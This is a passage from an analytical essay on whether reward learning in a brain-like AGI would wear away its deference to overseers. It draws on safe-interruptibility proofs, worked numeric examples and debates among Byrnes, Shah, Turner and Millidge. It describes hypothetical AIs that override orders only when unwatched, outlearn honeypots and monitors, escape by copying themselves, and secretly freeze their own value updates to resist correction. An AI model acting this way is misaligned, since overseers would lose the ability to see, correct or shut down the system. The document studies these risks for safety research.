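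Tang and Berseth later also observed churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC, three popular algorithms that learn a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic), as a brain-like AGI would. They also describe how churn in each adds to churn in the other. When the critic's values shift, the actor learns from distorted scores, and when the actor's behaviour shifts, the critic's targets change. Making PPO's networks larger increased the churn.

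Their remedy is a penalty for changing the network's outputs in situations outside the current batch of training data. With a network four times the usual width, the penalty raised PPO's average score on a simulated four-legged walker from about 3,000 to about 4,900. A similar penalty might keep the value of deferring steady while an assistant learned about proteins. It would not prevent the fall from 1 to 0.2, because that fall comes from what the assistant learns in the conflict cases.

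Long-running systems may be especially prone to churn. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on sequences of changing tasks. As the networks lost their ability to learn, churn grew worse, because the gradients for different situations became more alike and each update changed more of the estimates for other situations. Reducing churn helped the agents keep learning, and the method outperformed the alternatives in most of 24 environments.

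Engineers are also trying to limit interference through network design. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes layers that combine a fixed pathway with a learnable one. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), a classifier relearned old material while learning new material. Each such update changed 4.39% of its current predictions, or 0.33% when the researchers isolated the parameters involved. However, a classifier has no rewards to pursue, and its task is much simpler than an AGI's.

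An agent may fail to correct its value estimates for situations it rarely encounters. In an experiment from *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), an agent was trained with PPO in a small four-room grid. Its critic's value estimates were wrong for areas the agent seldom entered, and its behaviour there got worse. The agent then began to avoid those areas, so it never collected the experience that would have corrected the critic. Another method, which waited for the value estimates to settle before changing the agent's behaviour, found the best policy. Serious shutdown orders would presumably be rare too, so an AGI's estimate of the value of accepting one could stay wrong for a long time.

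Interference also appears when developers train language models by reinforcement learning on one subject after another. In the experiments in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), training on a new domain made models worse at earlier ones. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, try to limit such losses in models trained on following instructions, then chat, then mathematics. After each stage, their method records the main directions in which the network's parameters moved. When a later update would push the parameters back along one of those directions, the method cuts that part of the update to a fifth of its size. A similar rule might protect early training in deference from later, unrelated updates, although following a user's instructions is only loosely related to accepting correction.

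### Learning from being interrupted

In the conflict cases so far, the overseer gives an order and the system decides what to do. An overseer might instead have a switch that takes control away from the system. The system can't refuse at that moment, but it could learn from the experience and try to avoid the switch in future.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and its programmers give it more reward for fetching because that job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Half of its trips outdoors now end without a reward, so it has more reason to stay inside and sort, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

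Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, however often people interrupt it, it ends up behaving as though nobody would interrupt it again. They proved that *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, has this property and that *Sarsa*, another standard algorithm, lacks it because one term of its update rule is different.

In an example based on one of their proofs, a system can get a reward of 1 per step in one place, but an operator sometimes forces it to take an action that earns nothing. In another place, it can get 0.9 per step and is never interrupted. With γ at 0.5, the first place would be worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 without interruptions, and the second is worth 1.8.

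Q-learning updates its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the *best* action available next, whatever the system actually does. For entering the first place, this target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. An interruption doesn't change what the best action would have been, so the estimate stays at 2 and the system keeps going to the first place.

Sarsa uses the value of the action the system actually takes next. The forced action earns nothing and is worth at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so after an interruption Sarsa's target is at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the operator interrupts half the time, the average target is at most 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so the system learns to stay where the operator doesn't interrupt it.

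Orseau and Armstrong repaired Sarsa with a small change, so that after an interruption "Safe Sarsa" updates its estimate using an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator forced on it. The basic TD rule for V(s) lacks this correction, as ordinary Sarsa does, because it uses the state that actually came next. A brain-like AGI that used the rule unmodified would lower its estimate of any situation in which people tended to interrupt it.

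*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that an *on-policy* algorithm, meaning one that learns the value of the behaviour it is currently following, can ignore interruptions just as Q-learning does. Other researchers had suggested that being on-policy was what separated algorithms that are influenced by interruptions from those that ignore them. But one on-policy version of Sarsa ignores them because it updates with the action it selected instead of the action it ended up taking. By contrast, methods that search for whatever behaviour brings the most total reward have an incentive to steer towards situations with less oversight, for instance by disabling an off-switch in advance, and to choose behaviour that won't trigger an intervention.

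Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt point out that an algorithm that disregards all changes to its actions will disregard those caused by damage, so a robot using it wouldn't learn to protect its motors.

The proof for Q-learning relies on assumptions that a brain-like AGI would mostly violate:

- There are finitely many situations, and the system can get from any one of them to any other. A permanent shutdown breaks this condition, since nothing comes after it.
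- The system tries every action in every situation infinitely often. To leave room for this, interruptions must at first succeed only some of the time, with a probability that rises gradually towards certainty.
- The learning rate shrinks over time according to a suitable schedule. A system that is to keep adapting throughout its life needs a rate that stays above some minimum.
- Each estimate has its own entry in a table. When estimates share parameters, algorithms of Q-learning's type can fail to settle on the right values, even with a simple linear function, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes.

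Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the programmers have written a correct reward function, and ask only whether interruptions distort what the system learns from it. In a conflict case, the reward function itself gives more reward for overriding. If the assistant can choose whether to stop, it will learn through Q-learning that stopping yields a reward of 0.2 and carrying on yields 1, as in the worked example.

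Their result does extend to an idealised agent that plans using models of every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They proved that this agent can be safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. This works because they treat the interruption as part of the agent's own machinery rather than as an event in the world. The agent therefore plans as if interruptions didn't exist, and has no reason to avoid them.

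The example with values of 2 and 1.8 comes from Orseau and Armstrong's proof that the best policy for an agent that takes future interruptions into account is, in general, not safely interruptible. Such an agent can calculate that the first place is worth at most 1.75 and go to the second, without having to learn this from repeated experience as Sarsa does. A brain-like AGI would learn about its overseer's habits and the location of the off-switch the same way it learned about everything else, so its plans would take them into account. Orseau and Armstrong left open how to handle interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every morning, and suggested that these might need "a completely different solution".

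### New beliefs with the same values

Planning can also change a system's choices without changing its values, as when the climber stayed home because the wall was closed. In the same way, a system could start or stop deferring without any change in how much it values deference.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the research assistant values the success of its overseer's work at 1 and the solution of its protein puzzle at 0.6. When the overseer tells it to free the computers for the duller task, the assistant believes there is a 90% chance that doing so will help the overseer's work. The critic rates deferring at 0.9 and overriding at 0.6, so the assistant stops. Later, it reads in the project log that the overseer's department may cancel the duller task, and it lowers its estimate to 50%. Deferring is now worth 0.5, so at the next such order the assistant carries on with its puzzle,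 even though it has received no reward and values the two outcomes the same as before.

The assistant valued its overseer's success and had never valued being under the overseer's control. Both motives would have led to the same behaviour until it read the log, and training that rewarded it for stopping could have produced either one. A learning rule that kept every value perfectly fixed would not have prevented the change in its behaviour.

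Planning also makes deference less likely to survive just because the assistant never tries anything else. A simple learner has to override an order to learn the value of doing so, but a planner can imagine finishing the analysis. If its critic already rates finished analyses highly, the planner may rate overriding highly before ever doing it. Learning that overriding would bring innate reward might not be enough, since the critic scores plans by the values it has learned, which may not include reward for its own sake. The planner can also predict that shutdown would stop every project it values.

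Overseers could reverse a change in belief more easily than a change in value. If the overseer shows the assistant that the duller task is going ahead after all, the assistant will defer again at once. In the earlier example, information alone would not be enough to make an assistant that had already overridden ten orders defer again. Even if the programmers raised the reward for deferring to 1.2, someone would have to make the assistant defer six times before it preferred to do so.

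## The argument that lifelong reward learning wears deference away

The research assistant in the worked example gave up deferring after seven orders because the example gave overriding the larger reward. A real brain-like AGI would go the same way only if several further claims are true:

1. In some situations, innate reward for overriding exceeds innate reward for deferring.
2. The system meets such situations, and keeps meeting them.
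3. When overriding brings more reward than the critic predicted, TD learning raises the value of what the system did.
4. The lesson spreads to other situations where overriding would pay.
5. The planner acts on the new values, even in situations the system has never tried.

If all five claims are true, an AGI that sincerely defers at the start will still stop deferring eventually. Byrnes has defended versions of each, usually as part of a broader argument that an AGI trained by reward will come to want things its programmers never intended.

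### Where reward and deference come apart

Premise 1 would be false if programmers could write a reward function that always gave more reward for deferring. Byrnes doubts that they can, because of specification gaming, which Anthropic's *Reward tampering* describes as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. In Byrnes's examples, an AGI whose reward function counts positive feedback from people can get more reward by forcing them to give it, and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes one that kidnaps their families. If the reward function counts signs of happiness, the AGI can alter people so that they show more of them. The most direct version is wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. Most of these schemes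 involve overriding somebody, so a reward meant to produce deference can end up reinforcing the opposite.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect gaps. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls two reward functions *unhackable* if no change in behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. If a system may mix its actions at random, two reward functions can have this property only when one of them is constant, leaving aside pairs that rank all behaviour identically. Here is an invented example, with three ways of responding to an order:

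| Response | Worth to the overseers | Innate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and write full handover notes | 2 | 10 |
| Stop without notes | 1 | 1 |
| Ignore the order | 0 | 0 |

Both columns rank the responses the same way. But suppose an assistant has always stopped without writing notes, then switches to writing full notes for 40% of orders and ignoring the other 60%. Its average reward rises from 1 to 4, while its average worth to the overseers falls from 1 to 0.8. It could do this without acting at random, for example by writing notes for four of ten equally common kinds of order and ignoring the other six.

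This supports premise 1 less than it may seem to. Always writing full notes is best by both measures, so an assistant that went on learning could still end up behaving well. Unhackable pairs also exist whenever a system has only a finite set of policies. The drives that developers are likely to install support the premise more strongly. If the code rewards curiosity or profit, obeying an order to stop work reduces the system's reward. The policy with the highest reward will then ignore some of those orders, unless deferring brings enough reward to make up the loss.

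### Meeting the cases and learning from them

Programmers might keep a young system away from conflict cases until its deference was well established. A commenter under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* proposed something similar, an "alignment curriculum" in which people would teach an AGI the way they raise a child. Byrnes agreed that an AGI's goals would depend on its experience as well as its reward function. But the system would keep learning after deployment, and nobody can design the real world as a training environment. The research assistant meets conflict cases in its ordinary work, because its overseer has to redirect it whenever priorities change. The more absorbing the work, the more reward it gives up by stopping.

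Premise 3 mostly restates the TD rule. Because the rule fits an AGI's desires more and more closely to the reward function, Byrnes expects those desires to fit the programmers' mistakes as well. His *Self-dialogue* (2025) compares this to a river flowing to the sea. Programmers can try to channel the water but should expect it to flow through gaps they overlooked.

The rule leaves it unclear which part of an experience gains value. Suppose the assistant ignores an order, finishes its analysis and solves the puzzle. If its critic already values finishing an analysis at 1, and the reward is 1, there is no prediction error, so disobedience gains no value of its own. The assistant disobeys only because it cares more about its analyses than about the order. But suppose that working without permission usually brings more reward than working with it, perhaps because nobody else is using the computers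 at that hour. Then the prediction error is positive, and disobedience itself can gain value. The assistant overrides the order in both cases, but a learned value for disobedience would carry over more easily to orders that have nothing to do with proteins.

### Learning not to get caught

Overseers who notice an override can punish it, hoping the system will come to dislike overriding. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that it will instead come to dislike getting caught. His argument concerns *behaviour-based* ("behaviorist") reward, which depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the research literature works this way, including those that score a chatbot's answers. Such a function can penalise a lie only if the lie leaves some outward sign, so undetected lies go unpunished. The value function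 therefore learns from penalties that match detection exactly but dishonesty only roughly.

Suppose the research assistant gets a reward of 1 for overriding an order and 0.2 for deferring, and getting caught overriding subtracts 4. If the chance of getting caught is p, overriding yields an average reward of 1 − 4p, which is more than 0.2 whenever p is below 0.2.

| Chance of getting caught | Average reward for overriding | Reward for deferring |
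|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A brain-like AGI would know a good deal about its overseer's working hours and which computers keep logs, so its critic could learn to favour deferring when someone is watching and overriding when nobody is. An assistant that couldn't tell these situations apart would learn a single value for overriding.

The overseers' records might not show the change. Suppose they closely watch the assistant's handling of 900 out of 1,000 orders, when the chance p of catching an override is 0.5, and barely watch the other 100, when p is 0.05. At first, the assistant overrides 1% of orders at random. That makes ten overrides, nine of them under close watch, and the overseers catch four or five. Once the assistant has learned to tell when it is closely watched, it defers on those 900 orders and overrides the other 100, of which the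 overseers catch about five. Their records show deference to about 99.5% of orders in both periods, although the true figure has fallen from 99% to 90%. A formal test under close watch would show deference rising from 99% to 100%.

Heavier penalties would help up to a point. If the penalty for getting caught were 40, the assistant would gain from overriding only when p was below 0.02, and it would defer in all 1,000 cases. But it would still gain from overriding when the chance of detection was 1%, and a capable system could look for such situations or create them.

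Overseers could also set traps, known as *honeypots*, which look like opportunities to misbehave unobserved. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doubts that they can change what a system wants. Guards may catch and punish a prisoner several times for trying to escape, but he will still want to leave, and he will go if a riot later clears the prison of guards. Similarly, an AGI caught by a honeypot would learn that this particular opportunity was a trap, but it might still want to misbehave.

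Suppose half of the assistant's apparent opportunities to override are honeypots, which always catch it, and the other half are safe. If it can't tell them apart, overriding earns −1 on average, so it defers every time. If it learns to tell them apart with 95% accuracy, overriding when an opportunity looks safe earns 0.8 on average. The honeypots deter it only while its accuracy is below 80%.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that "don't mislead people" may not be simpler, in the relevant sense, than "don't mislead people if they might find out", since both rules require a model of what the other person believes. He is replying to the hope that a learning system would settle on the first rule because it is simpler, which is related to a hope expressed in John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment by Default*. Byrnes expects the system to learn the second rule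 first, because people show annoyance when they discover that someone has misled them. Learning programs can also handle exceptions, and he notes that MuZero can learn to avoid the ghosts in a Pac-Man game except when they turn blue.

Rohin Shah replied in the comments that the monitors, which might themselves be AI systems, only have to be good enough that the system can't systematically exploit them. He complained that Byrnes was assuming the hostile AI had perfect abilities but the helpful ones were flawed. The detection example partly supports Shah, since catching more than 20% of overrides is enough to make deferring more rewarding. But the overseers have to reach that rate in every kind of situation the assistant can recognise. With the 1,000 orders, their average chance of catching an override was above 45%, and the assistant still learned to override when they weren't looking. Byrnes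 revised his essay in response to grant that AI monitors might stop a system from progressing very far from small evasions towards serious ones, but he maintains that the system would still want to escape control if it were sure of getting away with it.

Byrnes has also considered whether human honesty works this way, through a pessimist and an optimist in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The pessimist suspects that Byrnes is honest because he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence, the pessimist argues, could devise lies with no chance of discovery, so nothing would stop it from lying. The optimist answers that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing when he is confident that he is right. This looks more like pride in being honest and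 correct than fear of what others will do. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of setup. He traces human pride to innate rewards that depend on what a person is thinking, so it gives little reassurance about a system whose rewards depend only on behaviour.

### How far the lesson spreads

An assistant that finishes one more analysis while its overseer is at lunch is a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous only if the habit spreads to serious matters. Premise 4 is that the habit will spread in this way. Byrnes compares the system to a small child who gets a thrill from climbing trees and play structures, and who then says he would like to go to outer space. His parents can easily keep him out of space, but to keep him from wanting to go, they would have to follow him around and stop him from ever enjoying being up high. Similarly,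 Byrnes thinks an AGI that has gained reward from trivial rule-breaking will like the idea of secretly copying itself onto the internet and gathering power there.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour widely applicable patterns of thought over narrow ones because it reinforces them in more circumstances. A general strategy that is useful in all of 100 tasks gets 100 times as many chances to earn reward as a habit that is useful in only one. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where the general strategy is to reason about what will earn reward. The more varied the training, the more likely this strategy was to take over, and enough variety made it dominant even when it was very improbable at the start. A brain-like AGI with a long and varied working life would be well placed to learn general strategies, although "override whenever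 it pays" is only one of the candidates.

Byrnes's point about exceptions also weakens his argument here. A critic that can learn when ghosts are safe to touch could learn that finishing an analysis without permission is fine and that stealing computers is terrible. He might answer that reward teaches the distinction about ghosts but not the one about theft, because an undetected theft brings no penalty. But a system that has never stolen anything has no reward history for theft. The value it assigns to theft would come from generalisation, and both its early training in deference and its later experience of small evasions would generalise. Nothing in the TD rule determines which of the two would prevail, so premise 4 is much less secure than the first three.

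Premise 5 concerns plans the system has never carried out. Shah argued that training reinforces only behavior that brings reward within a limited period, currently a short one, so a system should learn to seek power only if doing so brings reward within that period. Byrnes thought this was a poor guide to how planners behave. His ten-year-old, for example, has a 30-year career plan. Once a person finds an idea appealing, any plan that includes it becomes more appealing, however far ahead the plan extends.

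Escape would also be useful for almost any goal. Byrnes describes an escaped copy as a "friend on the outside". If the system in the laboratory wanted to write a great scientific paper, the copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters. The research assistant could work out that escape would help without having tried it, just as it could imagine finishing an analysis. Byrnes admits that the argument is not conclusive, because training does not always produce the strategy that would earn the most reward.

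### "Reward is not the optimization target"

In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained by reward will not necessarily want reward, because reward strengthens whatever habits of thought came before it. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may become keen on sitting without having any idea of its owner's training plan. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) restates the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing the concept of reward.

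The researcher Beren Millidge agreed about systems that learn habits from reward and do no planning, but pointed out that engineers can also build systems that search directly for whatever earns the most reward. AlphaGo-style programs combine the two by using trained networks to help them look ahead through possible moves. Millidge thinks AI will develop in this direction and that most of the danger will come from such systems. Turner replied that he would call such a system "reward-driven" only if most of its optimisation came from the search and not from its learned judgement of positions. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, does not meet that standard because it was still extremely good with the search turned off. Turner added that direct optimisation had not worked at scale.

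A brain-like AGI's critic scores plans by learned values, so the system could plan skilfully in pursuit of protein structures and have no interest in its reward signal. That lack of interest would not protect its deference, because none of the five premises requires the system to want reward. The assistant in the worked example changed its behaviour without wanting reward. Byrnes also allows for this in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, where the AI may simply want to write a good paper.

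Turner's point implies a limit on how closely the value function will come to match the reward function. A system that doesn't want reward has no reason to seek out situations where its values and its rewards disagree, so learning will correct its values only in the situations it happens to enter. The assistant in the worked example could therefore keep deferring as long as it never tried overriding.

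That protection would be weaker if training also produced a desire for reward, and there is now evidence that it can. Højmark and colleagues found that an OpenAI model became more inclined during reinforcement learning to do what it believed its grader would reward. A brain-like AGI with this motive could stop deferring as soon as it read in its own documentation that doing so would earn more reward, rather than after thousands of conflict cases.

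### People who turn reward down

People learn from reward throughout their lives, yet many refuse things they know they would find rewarding. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, he explains that an agent judges a possible change to itself by the values it has now. If he thinks the moon is wonderful and a villain threatens to blow it up, he won't solve the problem by convincing himself that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling. An AGI that valued deference might likewise avoid experiences that would weaken that value.

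A reader remarked that people fail at this all the time. Moreover, a person can avoid cigarettes completely, but the research assistant can't avoid receiving orders. It would be at risk even when it behaved well, because in the worked example every deferral lowered the value of deferring. To protect itself, it would have to notice this trend while it still wanted correction, and ask its overseers for a different reward function.

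People also turn down rewards for harming others. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a supernatural being that offers him a button every day. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV, and nobody would ever find out. He presses it. The offers get worse until, on the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses. But he thinks an AGI that had gained reward from small undetected offences would move on to larger ones.

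Byrnes explains the difference by saying that harming the aliens would always have consequences for him, because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. An AGI with behaviour-based reward would have no such reaction unless someone caught it. One commenter doubted that people are so reliable. They guessed that at least 1–5% would keep pressing the button, and attributed much of ordinary good behaviour to the police and to people's dependence on one another. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only to show that a learner of this general type *can* resist such rewards, without claiming how many people do.

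### Values learned from culture

Another commenter under the same post thought Byrnes overestimated the role of innate drives. On this view, people learn much of their morality from their culture as part of their world model, extend it by deliberate reasoning, and gradually absorb the results into their value functions. For most of history, people saw slaves suffer every day and felt no moral discomfort. Some people today feel strongly about the suffering of distant strangers because of years of exposure to ideas such as utilitarianism. If this view is right, a brain-like AGI could learn deference from human culture and feel it just as strongly, with no innate reward for it.

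Millidge defends a similar position at more length in *Computational anatomy of human values* (beren, 2023), which argues that human values exist mainly in a web of linguistic associations shaped by culture and personal history. Innate reward helps determine which concepts in this web feel good or bad.

Byrnes accepts that culture matters but thinks people absorb it because innate drives make them want to. They copy the habits of people they admire and ignore those of many others. He also doubts that any moral movement lacks a basis in innate drives. He traces concern for distant strangers to compassion, and xenophobia to something else innate, while a cause with no innate basis, such as making trees have an even number of leaves, attracts no campaigners. Large language models absorb human values by imitating text, and he considers today's models basically fine for that reason, but he expects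 brain-like AGI to involve no such imitation.

Even if the commenter is right about people, the erosion argument still partly holds, because reward can revise a cultural value that someone has absorbed into their value function, like everything else there. In an exchange with beren, Byrnes says that social drives and experience taught him to value integrity, and that he now feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he knows he won't get caught, though it isn't always enough.

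Millidge himself has observed that people very rarely defy basic bodily drives such as hunger, but depart much more often from their moral ideals. He attributes this to evolution, which hardwired the drives but left people to learn the ideals. An AGI with hardwired curiosity and culturally learned deference would have the same imbalance. Human cultures partly make up for it by repeating their lessons throughout life, through the approval and disapproval of parents, colleagues and strangers, and most people care what others think of them. An AGI would benefit from such reminders only if its reward function made approval matter to it.

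### Goal-directed and rule-like desires

Deference could also weaken more slowly, through competition between two kinds of desire. An assistant might have both a *goal-directed* desire about how the world turns out, such as wanting the protein puzzle solved, and a *rule-like* desire about how to act now, such as taking pride in stopping when told. The goal-directed desire might gradually gain more influence over what the assistant does, without the assistant ever seeming to abandon the rule-like one.

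A commenter under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that a powerful planner would treat rule-like desires as obstacles and find ways around them. The commenter gave the example of a person whose quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. The person can plan to wear a mask, and their dislike of the smell doesn't deter them from this plan, because it responds only to the smell. Similarly, if the research assistant finds it unpleasant to ignore an order, it might book the computers a month ahead so that nobody has a reason to give one. A goal-directed desire is harder to get around, because any plan that weakened it would make the goal less likely and so score badly.

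In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents the dispute through an imagined AGI that has a goal-directed desire for people to feel pleasure and a rule-like desire to respect social norms. The pessimist fears that the AGI will slowly shift the norms until they permit something horrible, such as filling the universe with matter that does nothing but feel bliss. The AGI need not intend this, just as human cultures have drifted a long way by following local incentives, with hardly anyone planning it.

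The optimist asks why the AGI's rule-like desires should be so short-sighted. An AGI that cared about respecting people would notice that its actions were steadily changing people's standards, and it would object. The optimist adds that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could look ahead. The pessimist calls this inconsistent, because the optimist had considered rule-like desires safe on the grounds that they don't aim at future outcomes, and now expects them to be far-sighted. The optimist replies that the AGI could care about the whole story of its life, including both behaving well today and bringing about a good future. The pessimist answers that these two aims will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the AGI will give the future enough weight when they do.

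The optimist also argues that there should be a range of intermediate strengths for the reward behind the goal-directed desire where it does something useful without taking over. A strong enough reward overrides everything else, and a weak enough one has no effect. The pessimist accepts this, though not as an airtight proof, and replies that it helps little if nobody knows the right setting. The optimist agrees that this is an open question. Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but that an AGI could still fail this way in practice if its designers got the balance wrong.

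A middle setting would have a drawback for deference. Suppose the reward for overriding varies evenly between 0 and 2 from one order to the next, and the system has learned these values accurately. If deferring earns 0.2, it defers to 10% of orders, and if deferring earns 1.2, it defers to 60%. Both desires still affect its behavior, but the system defers only when overriding would earn less. It therefore disobeys the orders that would require it to give up the most reward, and an order to shut down permanently would usually be one of them.

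## What happens when value updates are stopped

The erosion argument assumes that the value function keeps changing. If the updates stopped while the research assistant still preferred to defer, later rewards could not change that preference. In the worked example, the updates would have to stop within the first six deferrals, while Q(defer) was still above 0.6, the value the assistant gave to overriding. Updates to both estimates would have to stop. If only Q(defer) were fixed, at 0.72 after four deferrals, success in the assistant's ordinary work could still raise Q(override) above that.

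Either the system or its designers might stop the updates.

### A system that guards its own values

Byrnes's refusal to try cigarettes is an everyday example of what he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Such behavior in an agent is good for its programmers if they like its present desires and bad if they hoped to correct them.

In the version of the worked example where Q(override) is 0, the research assistant could protect itself this way by declining to experiment, because it goes on deferring as long as it never tries anything else. But when ordinary work has already raised Q(override) to 0.6, each deferral brings less reward than the critic predicted, which weakens the assistant's deference. To prevent this, the assistant would have to avoid getting orders, and so escape supervision, perhaps by working when its overseer is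 asleep.

An AGI would also have more direct methods, since code is much easier to edit than a brain. It could break into its own software and turn down a learning rate, or build a successor with different learning code. Byrnes also imagines it giving itself a button that holds each update until the AGI has inspected it and decided whether to allow it.

Byrnes illustrates why an agent would guard its desires with the example of a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and leads a disarmament project that has made steady progress for years. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because it would wreck the project. Almost any goal about the distant future gives an agent the same reason to preserve its current desires. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals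 to require the same intermediate steps. Byrnes thinks that an AGI without any long-range goals would be too ineffective to count as AGI, so he expects AGIs in general to guard their desires.

Byrnes calls this "a very strong default" rather than a certainty, because an agent's other desires can lead it to accept or even seek a change. People are wary of some changes, hence words like "brainwashing" and radical teenagers who tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative. Yet people often look back on decades of changing desires and feel that they have grown wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic could call this rationalisation, since nobody had a choice. A commenter doubted that the human example would carry over to much more capable systems, because most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence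 Research Institute, a safety research group, had tried and failed to design a motivation that wouldn't give an agent an incentive to protect its goals.

Even if the default holds, it may not protect deference. The argument applies best to goal-directed desires, which count against any plan that would weaken them. Pride in stopping when told is a rule-like desire that applies when someone gives an order. A plan to alter a learning rate next Tuesday involves no order, so the assistant's pride may not count against it. The same commenter argued more generally that short-sighted preferences give an agent no reason to prevent their removal. An assistant with both curiosity and this pride might therefore protect its curiosity and let its deference fade. It would protect deference reliably only if it also had a long-range goal of remaining correctable.

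A system that locks in its desires keeps whatever desires it has at that moment, which may depend on the order of its early experiences or even on the random numbers that initialised its network. Byrnes considers this a minor problem, because people can still make some guesses about the result. But an assistant could become able to edit itself, and so to lock in its desires, after it had learned to love puzzles but before it had learned to stop when told.

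### The permission problem

The disarmament campaigner can refuse the drug without violating their own values. A corrigible system is in a harder position, because corrigibility includes letting overseers change it. If it blocks an update without their approval, it is resisting modification, even if the update would have made it less corrigible. The assistant would face this problem if it noticed that its value for deferring had dropped from 1 to 0.72 over four orders and worked out that it would disobey the eighth.

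The assistant could report the trend to its overseers and suggest a remedy for them to decide on, such as a higher reward for deferring or a learning rate of zero for the estimates concerned. This fits Christiano's description of a system that keeps its overseers informed and helps them fix it. However, a value function that changes at every step produces far too many updates for people to approve one by one. The overseers would have to give standing permission to block updates of a certain kind, and the assistant would judge which updates were of that kind. Their decision would also depend on how the assistant described the problem, and a persuasive assistant might get permission for almost anything.

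Alternatively, the assistant could say nothing and set the learning rates to zero itself. It would go on deferring, and for a while everyone might be better off. But its overseers would be wrong about how it worked. If they later changed the reward for deferring, the change would have no effect, and they wouldn't know why. They also couldn't distinguish this assistant by its everyday behaviour from one that had secretly frozen its love of puzzles. The assistant would have put its own judgement about what it should want above theirs, which is what corrigibility is supposed to prevent.

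A third possibility is that the overseers want the update. Suppose that stopping certain experiments halfway ruins expensive samples, so the overseers reward the assistant for finishing them before it stops, deliberately making it less ready to stop. An assistant that wanted above all to preserve its habit of deferring would have a reason to resist this change, while a corrigible one would accept it. The disposition worth protecting is therefore a willingness to be changed by the overseers, which can mean becoming less deferential. This willingness offers no protection against overseers who knowingly train the system to be less corrigible and turn out to be mistaken.

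The assistant may not be able to tell which updates its overseers want, because programmers wrote the reward function and so, in a sense, chose every update it causes. For example, the reward for finishing experiments and the curiosity drive both make the assistant less inclined to stop, but the programmers intended only one of them to do so. The assistant would have to ask its overseers early, while it still cares about the answer. Asking is the only one of these policies that keeps it corrigible while protecting it from drift.

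### Early stopping

Designers can avoid the permission problem by stopping the value updates. Byrnes rules out switching off the learning that changes beliefs, because he considers that learning essential. He finds it "less crazy" to switch off the learning that changes desires. The simplest way to do this is *early stopping*, setting the value function's learning rate to zero everywhere after a fixed time.

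Stopping value updates might reduce an AGI's abilities only modestly. An assistant with a fixed value function could still work out that backing up its data would help it finish an analysis, but it would lose the habit of liking backups. Byrnes compares such habits to a cache, a store of ready-made answers that saves the planner from working out every time why a step is worth taking. He thinks that if an AGI needed these habits, designers could let them continue to form but keep them too weak to override the desires that matter for safety.

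Byrnes objects to early stopping because he expects the system to learn loopholes before the desire its programmers intended, as with the rule against misleading people. In statistics, early stopping works because a model being fitted to data tends to learn the broad pattern before the random noise, so stopping early leaves out the noise. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he adds that an AGI that wants a person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns honesty. If the assistant likewise learned to look as if it had stopped before it learned to stop, its motive would be wrong from the first update, and there would be no good time to freeze it. Other standard ways of favouring simple patterns, such as dropout and weight decay, would have the same problem.

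Developers who train language models on human feedback often use a different method. They penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because their estimate of what people like is reliable only near that behaviour. Byrnes thinks this penalty has little bearing on his problem, because it restrains behaviour and he is worried about desires. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never been, so the desire has not affected where he has travelled. An assistant could similarly come to want to override some kinds of order long before it received one. He also expects a useful AGI to invent and carry out new strategies, which a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would prevent.

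### Writing a desire into the value function

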